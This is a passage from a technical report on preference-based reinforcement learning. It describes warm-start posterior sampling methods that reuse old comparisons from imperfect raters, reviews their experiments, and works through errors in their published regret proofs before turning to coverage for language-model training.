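| PbTS (Wu and Sun) | Known prior; small eluder dimension | Cumulative, averaged over the prior | $\sqrt{T}$ with up to $T$ questions | Needs posterior draws, approximate in practice |
| Fixed reference (Wang and colleagues) | Known preference curve; base algorithm tolerates errors of size $g$ | Simple | $d^2/(m^2g^2)$ comparisons | Base algorithm plus a check of plausible rewards |
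| REGIME (Zhan and colleagues) | Reward linear in $d$ features; learnable dynamics | Simple | $d^2H^5/(m^2x^2)$ comparisons | Hard search over pairs of policies |
| OPRL (Pace and colleagues) | Logged moves and compared trajectories cover the best policy | Simple | $C_T/\sqrt{N_o} + C_R/(m\sqrt{n})$ | Practical with several neural networks |
| Sim-OPRL (Pace and colleagues) | Logged moves cover the best policy | Simple | $C_T/\sqrt{N_o} + 1/(m\sqrt{n})$ | Practical with several neural networks and a simulator |

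## How can old comparisons from an imperfect rater start a new round of learning?

Dueling posterior sampling and most of the other online methods start without any answers, so they may begin by asking questions that an archive of old comparisons could already settle. Suppose the delivery company kept 100 answers about the first two routes and can now send the robot anywhere. A Bayesian learner can update its prior with those answers before the first new trip. Agnihotri and colleagues call the result an informed prior, and learning that begins from it has a warm start. The hard part is deciding how much to trust answers from a rater who may have been careless or mistaken.

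### How much the old answers count

The old answers are evidence about the rater's own weights $\vartheta$. These in turn are evidence about the true weights $\theta$, and they count for more when the rater's knowledgeability $\lambda$ is high. If $\nu_0$ is the original prior, the informed prior is

$$\nu_1(\theta) \;\propto\; \nu_0(\theta) \int \Big[\prod_{n} \sigma\big(\beta\langle \phi(\tau_n^+) - \phi(\tau_n^-),\, \vartheta\rangle\big)\Big]\; \mathcal{N}\big(\vartheta;\, \theta,\, I/\lambda^2\big)\, d\vartheta,$$

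where $\tau_n^+$ is the winner of the $n$th old comparison and $\tau_n^-$ the loser. The integral averages over everything the rater might believe. It stands outside the product because a single set of beliefs produced all the answers.

Both papers by Agnihotri and colleagues give a shorter formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the answers as if they were independent given $\theta$. With enough answers, that formula would make the learner certain about $\theta$ even if the rater were mistaken. The loss function in their practical algorithms avoids this by keeping $\vartheta$ as a separate unknown.

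Suppose a rater with $\beta = 5$ preferred the second route in 88 of the 100 answers, and every route's value had the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 under the original prior. The learner's beliefs then depend heavily on $\lambda$.

| Knowledgeability $\lambda$ | Expected lead of the second route over the first | Probability that the second is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | over 99.9% |
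| 5 | 0.38 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 50% |

With $\lambda = 100$, a draw from the informed prior ranks the second route first 56% of the time and the third route first 44% of the time. The third route's share rose from one third, even though none of the old answers involved that route, because they ruled out the first route.

The third route's absence from the logs could also be evidence. If a skilled dispatcher chose the logged trips, a route they never used is probably a poor one. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the choice of logged actions makes the prior more informative in this way, but their loss treats that choice as a constant, so the learner infers nothing from it. Ignoring the choice is safer unless someone knows who chose the trips and why.

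### The shared loss

Both of their algorithms look for the pair of vectors $(\theta, \vartheta)$ that is most probable given the data. For the old comparisons, this means minimising

$$-\sum_{n} \log\sigma\big(\beta\langle \phi(\tau_n^+) - \phi(\tau_n^-),\, \vartheta\rangle\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|\theta - \vartheta\|^2 \;+\; \frac12 (\theta - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\theta - \mu_0).$$

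The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which contains only the rater's vector. The second penalises the distance between the rater's vector and the true one. The third pulls the true vector toward the prior mean $\mu_0$, and the prior covariance $\Sigma_0$ determines how strongly. When $\beta$ is fixed, the expression is convex, so a standard optimiser can find the minimum.

A small $\lambda$ makes the distance between the two vectors cheap. The comparisons can then move $\vartheta$ a long way while $\theta$ stays close to the prior. Suppose the answers have fixed the rater's weight for some feature at $v$, and the prior for the true weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of the true weight is

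$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + 1}\, v,$$

which is 96% of $v$ for $\lambda = 5$, half of it for $\lambda = 1$ and 4% for $\lambda = 0.2$. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner ignores the old answers completely. At very large $\lambda$ the two vectors merge, and the learner takes the rater's idea of the reward for the truth.

If the archive contains answers from several raters, each rater can have a separate vector $\vartheta_i$ with its own $\beta_i$ and $\lambda_i$. The loss then has one comparison term and one distance penalty per rater.

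### warmPref-PS: old comparisons, new rewards

Agnihotri and colleagues designed their 2024 algorithm, warmPref-PS, for a linear bandit, in which each option, or arm, is a list of features $a$. Choosing an arm yields a numerical reward $\langle a, \theta\rangle$ plus Gaussian noise, and there are no dynamics to learn. They intend it for language models, where each arm is a possible response, the old comparisons come from people in general, and the new scores come from one user or a trained model that rates responses.

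The algorithm works as follows:

1. Build the informed prior from the old comparisons.
2. Draw a reward vector from the current beliefs.
3. Choose the arm that would be best if the draw were true.
4. Observe the numerical reward.
5. Update the beliefs and return to step 2.

The learner aims for low cumulative regret. The new rewards enter the loss as squared errors, $\frac12\sum_s (R_s - \langle a_s, \theta\rangle)^2$. These rewards depend on the true vector, not the rater's, so they can correct the rater's mistakes. Suppose the rater is convinced that the first route is better by 0.1, but the second is actually better by 0.4, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the learner assumes $\lambda = 5$, about seven trips on each route are enough, on average, for its estimate to favor the second route. If it assumes $\lambda = 100$, it needs about 2,500 trips on each. A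 learner that overestimates a mistaken rater's reliability can eventually recover, but this may take longer than the whole learning period.

An extension in the paper's appendix lets the learner request new comparisons as well. When the two best arms under the current draw look nearly equal, the learner asks the original rater to compare them, at a fixed cost. Agnihotri and colleagues report only preliminary results and leave the formula for "nearly equal" to later analysis.

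### PSPL: old comparisons, new comparisons

Agnihotri and colleagues presented Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. It deals with multi-step tasks whose dynamics are also unknown, and the only feedback it receives during learning is more comparisons.

1. Update the beliefs about the reward with the old labels, and the beliefs about the dynamics with every logged move from one state to the next.
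2. Run a fixed number of episodes in the manner of dueling posterior sampling, each with two independent draws, one trajectory per draw and one question to the rater.
3. After the last episode, deliver the policy that is best under the most probable reward and dynamics.

The logged transitions are useful however bad the labels are, because a rater's mistakes don't affect where an action leads. The main differences from dueling posterior sampling are an informed prior, a logistic preference curve with explicit $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and a focus on simple regret.

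Unlike warmPref-PS, PSPL cannot detect a rater's sincere mistakes, because its new comparisons enter the loss in the same way as the old ones, through the rater's vector $\vartheta$. Further episodes improve the estimate of what the rater believes, but $\lambda$ still determines how closely $\vartheta$ is tied to $\theta$.

### Draws from noisy optimisation

Both algorithms need to sample from the posterior, which has no simple formula because it combines a logistic likelihood with a Gaussian prior. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore use Bayesian bootstrapping. For each sample, they add random noise to the loss, minimise it, and take the location of the minimum as the sample.

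The noise has two parts. First, each comparison gets a random weight of 0 or 1, so every optimisation sees a different subset of the answers. Second, random vectors $\theta'$ and $\vartheta'$ shift the centre of the prior and the expected difference between the two reward vectors:

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|\theta - \vartheta + \vartheta'\|^2 + \frac12 (\theta - \mu_0 - \theta')^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\theta - \mu_0 - \theta').$$

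(warmPref-PS also adds Gaussian noise to each observed reward.)

No old answer involves the third route, so reweighting the answers can't change that route's estimated value. In the simple case with one feature per route, the estimate is the prior mean plus the random shift, which is exactly a draw from the prior. Without the shift, the estimate would be the same in every draw, and the robot might never try the third route.

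For routes that the answers do cover, the spread comes from the random weights. If each answer is kept with probability one half, about 44 of the 88 answers for the second route and 6 of the 12 for the first remain, but these counts vary from draw to draw. The estimated gap therefore has a standard deviation of 0.062 across draws, which matches the true uncertainty about what the rater believes.

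This match depends on the probability $p$ of keeping an answer. In large samples, the variance of the draws is $(1-p)/p$ times what it should be. Agnihotri and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ in 2024, which makes the factor 1, but for PSPL they chose the values that performed best, 0.6 for old comparisons and 0.75 for new ones, which give factors of 0.67 and 0.33. Draws based mostly on new comparisons therefore have only 58% of the correct standard deviation, so the learner explores less than it would with exact posterior sampling. The method is also rough when the archive is small. With five old answers and $p = 0.5$, one draw in 32 drops all of them.

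Anyone who implements the algorithms should also check three details in the printed versions:

- The random shifts are centred on $\mu_0$, which the formula already includes. A prior with a mean other than zero would therefore count its mean twice. Shifts centred on zero fix this.
- In PSPL, the noise does not touch the prior for the dynamics. An action that nobody has tried thus has the same estimated dynamics in every draw. Drawing the dynamics from their Dirichlet distribution, as dueling posterior sampling does, would fix this.
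- The bootstrapped PSPL delivers the policy from one final noisy draw instead of the most probable one. If the learner is 90% sure which of two policies is better, it delivers the other about 10% of the time. Switching the noise off for the last step would usually lower simple regret.

### Tests of warmPref-PS

Agnihotri and colleagues tested warmPref-PS on simulated problems with ten arms and four features. By default, the learner started with 20 old comparisons from a rater with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$, and then had 100 rounds with numerical rewards. They averaged every result over five runs.

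Regret fell as the rater became more deliberate or more knowledgeable, and as the archive grew. Five old comparisons from a rater with $\beta = 5$, described as mediocre, reduced cumulative regret by 25% to 50%.

The set-up helps to explain why five answers have such a large effect. The ten arms share four features, so five comparisons can provide information about every arm, including the three or four that typically appear in none of them. Each answer can also be worth many rewards. If two arms are nearly equal and rewards have a noise of 1, as the loss assumes, one answer from a rater with $\beta = 5$ gives as much information about the gap as 12 rewards from each arm. This rater is mediocre only in deliberateness, since each of their weights is off by about 0.01 at the default $\lambda$ of 100.

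Further tests varied the number of features and the correlation between the arms. The table gives cumulative regret for warmPref-PS and two posterior-sampling methods that do not use the old comparisons.

| Features | Correlation | Plain posterior sampling | LinTS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 |
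| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 |

The warm start lowered regret by 39% to 46%. The gaps exceed 20 and the reported spreads are at most about 3, so five runs are enough to show that chance is an unlikely explanation. Five runs are much less reliable for detecting rare failures. A method that fails badly in one run out of ten would show no failure in five runs 59% of the time.

The table doesn't separate the value of the old data from the value of modelling competence, because the two other methods had no old data. warmPref-PS also beat a hybrid version of DPO, which is a better baseline because it also trains on the old comparisons. The hybrid converts the resulting policy into estimated rewards and then updates them online. But it chooses a random arm in 16% of rounds, however much it has learned, so part of its regret comes from this crude exploration rather than from its treatment of the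 rater.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested learners with the wrong model of the rater. In one test the rater always picked the arm they thought better, while the learner expected occasional slips. warmPref-PS still beat the other methods, but this error is mild, because a rater with $\beta = 10$ already picks the better arm 98% of the time when the gap is 0.4. A wrong value of $\beta$ raised regret, but warmPref-PS kept its advantage, as in the tests with a wrong $\lambda$ or an estimated $\beta$ described earlier.

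### Tests of PSPL

Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two small control tasks. One was RiverSwim, which Novoseller and colleagues had also used. The other was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the main test, PSPL had 1,000 old comparisons from a simulated rater with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 50$. Each curve is an average over five runs.

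PSPL had lower simple and cumulative regret than dueling posterior sampling and the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. The optimistic algorithm was run without the old comparisons because its designers did not specify how to use them, so PSPL's advantage over it partly reflects 1,000 extra comparisons. Dueling posterior sampling did start from the old data, which makes PSPL's advantage over it better evidence for PSPL. That advantage could still come from the logistic preference curve, the known rater competence or both.

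PSPL also beat DPO and a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), both of which learned only from the old comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that online learning is necessary to find the best policy. The experiment supports this for archives like theirs, but it doesn't test whether PSPL uses new comparisons better than an online version of DPO would.

As with warmPref-PS, PSPL's regret fell when $\beta$, $\lambda$ or the number of old comparisons rose. The ablations, which change one part of the set-up at a time, showed the same pattern as before when the values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ were wrong. PSPL also continued to outperform the other methods when the rater made no mistakes, with $\lambda$ at 10 and at 1,000. The appendix describes the same two ways of estimating $\beta$ as the 2024 paper, but the ablations don't test them.

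In all these tests, a program generated the old answers from roughly the model that the learner assumes. This is a fair way to check whether the algorithm uses competence correctly when the model holds, but it doesn't test how PSPL copes with other errors that people make, such as judging clips by the quality of the decisions or favouring trips filmed in daylight. Testing the effect of serious misconceptions would also take many more runs, because with $\lambda = 2$ there is an 18% chance that none of five simulated raters would have the first two routes in the wrong order.

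### Images from Pick-a-Pic

The largest experiment uses existing human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 comparisons between images that a model generated from the same written prompt. Agnihotri and colleagues used 50,000 of these comparisons to build the informed prior. They treat generating an image as an episode of 50 steps, where the state is the prompt and the unfinished image, and the action is the noise that the policy removes.

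The reward model is very simple for such a task. It has three features per step: how well the finished image matches the prompt, how much noise the step removes, and how far along the process is. The last feature adds up to the same total for every image, so it cancels in every comparison, leaving only two features to explain why people prefer one image to another.

In the online phase, the new answers came from a formula rather than from people. The formula combines two existing reward models, with 70% of the weight on one that predicts human preferences and 30% on one that scores beauty, and it made no mistakes as a rater. The same formula then scored the final images. PSPL scored higher than dueling posterior sampling on the sample prompts that Agnihotri and colleagues present, with about the same training time (3.7 hours against 3.5). This shows that PSPL was better at finding what the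 formula rewards, but human judges would be needed to test whether people prefer its images.

It is also unclear how much the old comparisons helped. The online phase ran for 100,000 episodes per group of prompts and added one new comparison per episode, for a total twice the size of the archive. Agnihotri and colleagues report no run without the archive, so the warm start might have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 280 hours to supply the new comparisons for a single group. Agnihotri and colleagues motivate PSPL with the case where little online feedback is available, and a test with a few hundred new answers would fit that case better.

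The set-up also mixes two raters with different tastes, the human raters in Pick-a-Pic and the scoring formula. The version of the loss with one vector per rater was made for this situation and would let the learner treat the human answers as partial evidence about what the formula rewards, much as warmPref-PS treats the general population as partial evidence about a single user. Agnihotri and colleagues instead assumed a perfectly competent rater for ease of comparison, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles imperfect raters.

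All of these results come from the algorithms' own developers. Agnihotri's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents both algorithms again with the same experiments, so it is not an independent check. In the checklist printed with the PSPL paper, the authors promised to release their code later. Without that code, anyone repeating the tests has to rebuild the algorithm from the paper and decide how to handle the double-counted prior mean and the final noisy draw.

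## Do the guarantees for such a warm start hold?

Both warm-start algorithms have published regret bounds, but neither bound is sound as printed. The warmPref-PS bound fails when the rater is very deliberate. The proof for PSPL has errors that cannot be fixed by changing the constants, and its conclusion that regret vanishes with enough episodes is false for a rater with mistaken beliefs.

The PSPL paper by Agnihotri and colleagues went through peer review, and its proceedings entry shows no correction. In December 2025, Agnihotri still listed the warmPref-PS paper as submitted to a journal. The checks below are calculations made for this report from the printed formulas, with each step shown so that readers can repeat them.

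### The bound for warmPref-PS

Agnihotri and colleagues bound the cumulative regret, averaged over the prior, by means of a shortlist. The list contains every arm that won at least one old comparison and every arm that never appeared in one. If the list is short and almost certainly includes the best arm, posterior sampling should spend few rounds on anything else. With $A$ arms, $T$ rounds and $N$ old comparisons, the bound is

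$$\sqrt{T f_2\big(\ln f_2 + f_1 \ln(A/f_1)\big)} \;+\; 2\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\big(T\tilde f_1 + 1\big), \qquad f_1 = \tilde f_1 + \frac1T.$$

Here $f_1$ is meant to limit the probability that the list misses the best arm, and $f_2$ the expected length of the list:

$$\tilde f_1 = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(a-(A-1)g)}}\right)^{N} + (1-\mu_{\min})^{2N},$$

$$f_2 = \min\left(A^2g^2 + \frac{NA}{T\beta}\big(1+e^{Ag-\beta a}\big)^{-N} + \frac{2}{T},\; A\right).$$

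Deliberateness enters mainly through $g = \min(1, \ln(T\beta)/\beta)$, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Knowledgeability enters through $a = \sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,T)}/\lambda$, where $d$ is the number of features. The rarest arm fills each place in an old comparison with probability $\mu_{\min}$, so $N$ comparisons all omit it with probability $(1-\mu_{\min})^{2N}$.

In the default experiment, with ten equally common arms, 100 rounds, 20 old comparisons, $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$, the bound is 60. The general theorem behind it gives 48 for a learner that ignores the old comparisons and keeps all ten arms on the list, so the bound cannot explain the benefit found in the experiments. The bound is also 60 for a rater with $\lambda = 1$, whose weights are off by about 1 each, because of the factor $A-1$ in the exponent. The preceding line of the proof does not justify this factor, since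 the gap between two arms appears there only once.

With a fixed archive, the term $T\tilde f_1$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Agnihotri and colleagues reply that the term behaves like a constant as the archive grows, but this holds only if the archive keeps growing with $T$.

The more serious error concerns the length of the list. A poor arm stays on the list if it ever beat a worse one, so with ten arms, a flawless rater and plenty of comparisons, nine arms remain. The list always contains at least one arm, because one arm won the first comparison. But in the default experiment with $\beta$ raised to 200, $f_2$ is 0.27, and its logarithm is negative enough that the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The claim that regret becomes constant for a large archive from a near-perfect rater depends on $f_2$ being in this impossible range.

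A separate theorem states how many old comparisons are enough to identify the best arm when the rater knows the true reward. For two arms that look equally good beforehand, it requires

$$N > \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon - 1)}{\beta\Delta}$$

comparisons for an error probability of $\epsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.4 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is eight comparisons. A majority of eight such answers is right only 71% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 68. The proof gets its lower figure by assuming that all $N$ answers favour the better arm.

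A sound regret bound for warmPref-PS should be achievable. The argument that Novoseller and colleagues used for dueling posterior sampling gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the initial uncertainty about which option is best. If rewards are bounded, the same argument applies to a prior informed by the archive, with $E$ as the uncertainty that the archive leaves. Suppose only the first two routes exist. For $\lambda = 5$, the 100 old answers make the learner 91% sure that the second is best, which reduces $E$ from 0.69 to 0.30 and the bound by about a third. For $\lambda = 1$, the learner is only 58% sure, and the bound falls by 1%.

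### What the PSPL theorem claims

PSPL's bound concerns simple regret. Agnihotri and colleagues first limit the probability that the rater errs on an old comparison:

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,N)}}{\lambda} - \beta\Delta_{\min}\right) + \frac1N.$$

Here $B$ limits the total size of a trajectory's features, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest true gap in return among the old pairs. From $\gamma$ they calculate the probability that a policy estimated from the archive fails to be the best one:

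$$\delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}.$$

The theorem then says that after $T$ new episodes, with probability at least $1-3\delta_1$,

$$\text{simple regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2TSA/\delta_1)}{2T(1+L)-L}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1},$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. If this were right, regret would fall exponentially with the size of the archive and like $1/\sqrt T$ with the number of new episodes.

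### A sign that rewards ignorance

A smaller $\lambda$ means that the rater knows less, but it makes the exponent in the formula for $\gamma$ more negative, so the rater appears to make fewer errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\gamma$ falls to $1/N$.

The mistake is in one step of the proof. Let $e$ be the largest error in any of the rater's weights. The line before the step reads, in this notation,

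$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le 1 - \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta B e - \beta\Delta_{\min})}.$$

Since $1 - 1/(1+e^x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, both signs in the exponent should change. The result should be $1/(1+\exp(\beta\Delta_{\min} - \beta Be))$, but the printed line changes only one sign and has $\beta\Delta_{\min} + \beta Be$ in the exponent.

For $B=1$, $d=4$ and $N=1{,}000$, the proof uses $e = 4.07/\lambda$, a limit that the rater's errors exceed with probability at most $1/N$. With $\beta = 10$ and a gap of 0.1, the two versions give very different results.

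| Knowledgeability $\lambda$ | Largest weight error $e$ | Printed bound on the error rate | Bound with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.001 | Above 1, so no limit |

Like the paper, the corrected column replaces $1/(1+e^y)$ with the larger $e^{-y}$. Without that replacement, the bounds are 0.45 and 1.00. The features of two trajectories can also differ by $2B$ instead of $B$, which raises the 0.45 bound to 0.65.

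The experiments in the same paper agree with the corrected sign, since regret fell as $\lambda$ rose.

The lemma fails even with the sign corrected, because it defines an error as picking the trajectory that scores lower under the rater's own weights $\vartheta$, not under the true returns. Suppose a rater with $\beta = 50$ believes that the first route is better by 0.1, when it is actually worse by 0.4. They contradict that belief less than 1% of the time, so less than 1% of their answers count as errors, although more than 99% are wrong about the true returns. The proof assumes that the trajectory a rater favours is truly better by at least $\Delta_{\min}$, which is false for this rater.

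### Counting wins and losses

The next part of the proof builds a policy from the old answers by counting trajectories. For each state and step, the net count is the number of preferred trajectories that pass through the state minus the number of rejected ones, and each action in that state has a net count too. If the state's net count is at least $N(1-\gamma)/2$, the policy takes the action with the highest net count. Otherwise it picks at random among the actions whose net count is zero or negative.

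To limit how often a good state falls short of this threshold, the proof treats the net count plus $N$ as the number of successes in $2N$ trials, each with probability $1-\gamma$. That number has a mean of $2N(1-\gamma)$, and it has to reach $N + N(1-\gamma)/2$. The difference is

$$2N(1-\gamma) - N - \frac{N(1-\gamma)}{2} = \frac{N(1-3\gamma)}{2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a count strays from its mean, then gives a failure probability of at most

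$$e^{-N(1-3\gamma)^2/4} \qquad \text{for } \gamma < \tfrac13.$$

The paper has $e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}$ instead, which shrinks as the rater gets worse. For $N = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the printed limit is about $10^{-73}$ and the corrected one is 0.78. Above $\gamma = 1/3$, the inequality gives no limit because the average net count is below the threshold. With 1,000 comparisons and the earlier error rate of 0.45, the average is 100 and the threshold is 275.

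The second term of $\delta_2$ contains a similar error. Rederiving it gives $e^{-N(1-\gamma)(1-2\gamma)^2/4}$ for $\gamma$ below one half. Each term covers only one state at one step, so a guarantee for the whole policy would have to sum both terms over all $SH$ state-step pairs.

But the counting rule fails even with a perfect rater. Every trip starts at the depot, so each comparison adds one preferred and one rejected visit there, and the depot's net count is always zero. That is below the threshold, so the policy picks at random among the actions without a positive net count. If the second route won 88 of 100 comparisons with the first, the net counts are −76 for the first route, 76 for the second and 0 for the third. The policy then chooses between the first and third routes and never takes the second, which the rater preferred.

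More comparisons don't help. If trips can start in several places, the net counts of the starting states still add up to zero, so at least one starting state always falls below the threshold. The best policy cannot avoid that state, because the policy doesn't affect where a trip starts.

### The missing third route

The success probability of $1-\gamma$ also assumes that nearly every preferred trajectory passes through each state that matters, but neither $\gamma$ nor $\delta_2$ includes any measure of the logs' coverage. Agnihotri and colleagues say they replace concentrability coefficients with visit counts, and that low counts raise the failure probability. But the only count in the formulas is $N$, the total number of comparisons.

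Suppose the delivery robot's logs hold 1,000 comparisons of the first two routes, and the third route is equally likely to be worth 1.4 or 0.1. With the printed $\gamma$ of 0.16, two states, three actions, two steps and $\delta_1 = 0.01$, the theorem's bound on simple regret after one new episode is less than $10^{-30}$.

No learner can do that. The best single question for this choice compares the third route with the second, and a rater with $\beta = 5$ answers it wrongly 12% of the time if the third is worth 1.4 and 1.1% of the time if it is worth 0.1. If the robot follows the answer, its average shortfall is

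$$\tfrac12(0.12 \times 0.4) + \tfrac12(0.011 \times 0.9) \approx 0.03.$$

This calculation lets the rater know the returns perfectly, so the failure has nothing to do with competence.

### The online half of the proof

The rest of the proof compares the return that a policy would earn under the sampled reward and dynamics with the return it really earns. It splits the difference into steps. At each step, the error has two parts, one from the sampled reward $\hat r$ and one from the sampled dynamics $\hat P$:

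$$\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big| \;+\; H\,\big\|\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

The printed inequality contains only the second part. If the robot knows exactly where every road leads, the dynamics error is zero, and the inequality implies that the sampled return of the third route must be correct, even though the robot still has to learn the reward. The same gap is easiest to see in the paper's version of the theorem for bandits, because a bandit has no dynamics and only reward errors are possible. The second part also requires the sampled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but draws from a Gaussian distribution can fall outside that range.

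The $1/\sqrt T$ rate depends on another impossible step. To make every state–action pair contribute more data in every episode, the proof requires

$$\tfrac14\, w(s,a) \ge H\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta'} + H,$$

where $w(s,a)$ is the expected number of visits to the pair in one episode and $\delta'$ is a small error probability. An episode has only $H$ steps, so $w$ is at most $H$, while the inequality requires more than $4H$. In the two-step example with $\delta' = 0.01$, it would take 65 visits. An inequality like this could hold for visits summed over many episodes, but only for pairs that the algorithm keeps choosing. Posterior sampling soon stops visiting pairs that look poor.

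The proof also covers a different policy from the one that PSPL delivers. It relies on a reward and dynamics drawn from the posterior, which have the same distribution as the true ones given the data. PSPL instead delivers the policy that is best under the most probable reward and dynamics, which generally do not have that distribution. This is easy to fix, because the learner could deliver the policy with the highest average return over the posterior. On average over the prior, that policy does at least as well as one based on a single draw.

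### What more episodes cannot fix

No proof could show that regret goes to zero for every $\lambda$, because new comparisons from the same rater do not remove the uncertainty of roughly $1/\lambda$ about each true weight.

One can calculate what this costs. Suppose each of three routes has its own weight with a standard normal prior, and the learner has asked so many questions that it knows the rater's ranking perfectly. Its best choice is the rater's favourite. Knowing the true weights would earn 0.85 on average, the expected maximum of three standard normal draws. The correlation between a true weight and the rater's version of it is $\lambda/\sqrt{\lambda^2+1}$, and choosing the rater's favourite earns that fraction of 0.85. The simple regret that remains is therefore

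$$0.85\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+1}}\right),$$

which is 0.016 for $\lambda = 5$, 0.09 for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.25 for $\lambda = 1$. The theorem's bound goes to zero in all three cases.

The main experiments used $\lambda = 50$, which puts the floor at 0.0002 in this example, far too low to notice in a regret curve averaged over five runs. warmPref-PS has no such floor because its online rewards come from the true weights.

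### What survives, and what a sound theorem would need

The algorithms don't depend on the proofs, since neither one uses $\gamma$, $\delta_2$ or the shortlist when it runs. The experiments measured regret directly, so the lower regret is still evidence for the methods, within the limits of simulated raters and small tasks. Without the guarantees, though, there is no reason to expect the same results in untested settings.

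Parts of the PSPL proof are also sound. Suppose some rule identifies the best policy from the archive with probability $1-\delta$. A draw from the exact posterior has the same distribution as the truth, so it disagrees with the rule no more often than the truth does. The draw therefore identifies the best policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Agnihotri and colleagues also prove that the average probability of drawing a wrong policy never rises as data comes in. With these two results, any correct analysis of the archive would give a guarantee for posterior sampling.

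According to another lemma, PSPL tries every reachable state and action infinitely often. The proof uses a step from dueling posterior sampling, which has Gaussian reward beliefs, but PSPL's beliefs are not Gaussian. If the lemma can be repaired, it would support convergence to the policy the rater likes best.

A correct theorem could begin by separating the rater's mistakes from the learner's. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under reward weights $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the delivered policy. Assume a standard normal prior for the weights and data that depends on the true weights only through the rater's. Given $\vartheta$, the average true weights are $k\vartheta$ with $k = \lambda^2/(\lambda^2+1)$, and so

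$$\text{simple regret} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi) - k\,\mathbb{E}\max_\pi J_\vartheta(\pi)}_{\text{floor set by the rater}} \;+\; k\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi J_\vartheta(\pi) - J_\vartheta(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{regret by the rater's own weights}}.$$

This identity follows from subtracting and adding $k\,\mathbb{E}\max_\pi J_\vartheta(\pi)$. If $\lambda = 2$ and the robot's remaining shortfall is 0.1 by the rater's own weights, the true simple regret in the three-route example is $0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.17$.

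Only the second part can shrink with more data, and it is an ordinary preference-learning problem with a rater who knows the reward. Bounds such as those of Zhan and colleagues could limit it, but someone would first have to adapt them to weights with no fixed maximum. The resulting theorem would need a coverage coefficient for the old comparisons, so that a thousand answers about two routes do not count as evidence about a third. It would also need a separate term for the dynamics and a rate at which new episodes reduce the reward error. That rate depends on the slope of the logistic curve.

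## What changes when the policy is a language model?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. The dynamics are trivial because each action only adds its token to the text. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after training on example responses. Often it also generated the responses that raters compared, in which case it is the behaviour policy too. As in DPO, a KL penalty with weight $\kappa$ keeps the trained policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

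Coverage gets much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible 53-token summaries. Most are gibberish, but coverage is poor even for the sensible ones. If a good policy is twice as likely as the reference to choose each token of a summary, it is $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) times as likely to write that summary.

Per-step coverage was enough in Ren and Xie's result, but it doesn't help with language models, because responses don't share states the way delivery trips share junctions. The state includes every earlier token, so two responses that differ in their first word never reach the same state again. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) notes that the per-step and per-trajectory measures therefore coincide for language models.

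### Why DPO needs more coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) compares DPO with training on a separate reward model when both start from the same fixed set of comparisons. The paper calls the reward-model approach online because the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score, although raters give no new labels.

The two approaches need different kinds of coverage. Global coverage limits the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to some $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and response. Local coverage limits it to $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If $e$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference's own responses, the shortfall in expected reward minus the KL penalty is at most a constant times

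$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e} \;\;\text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{e} \;\;\text{for online training}.$$

Since $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, the online guarantee is at least as good.

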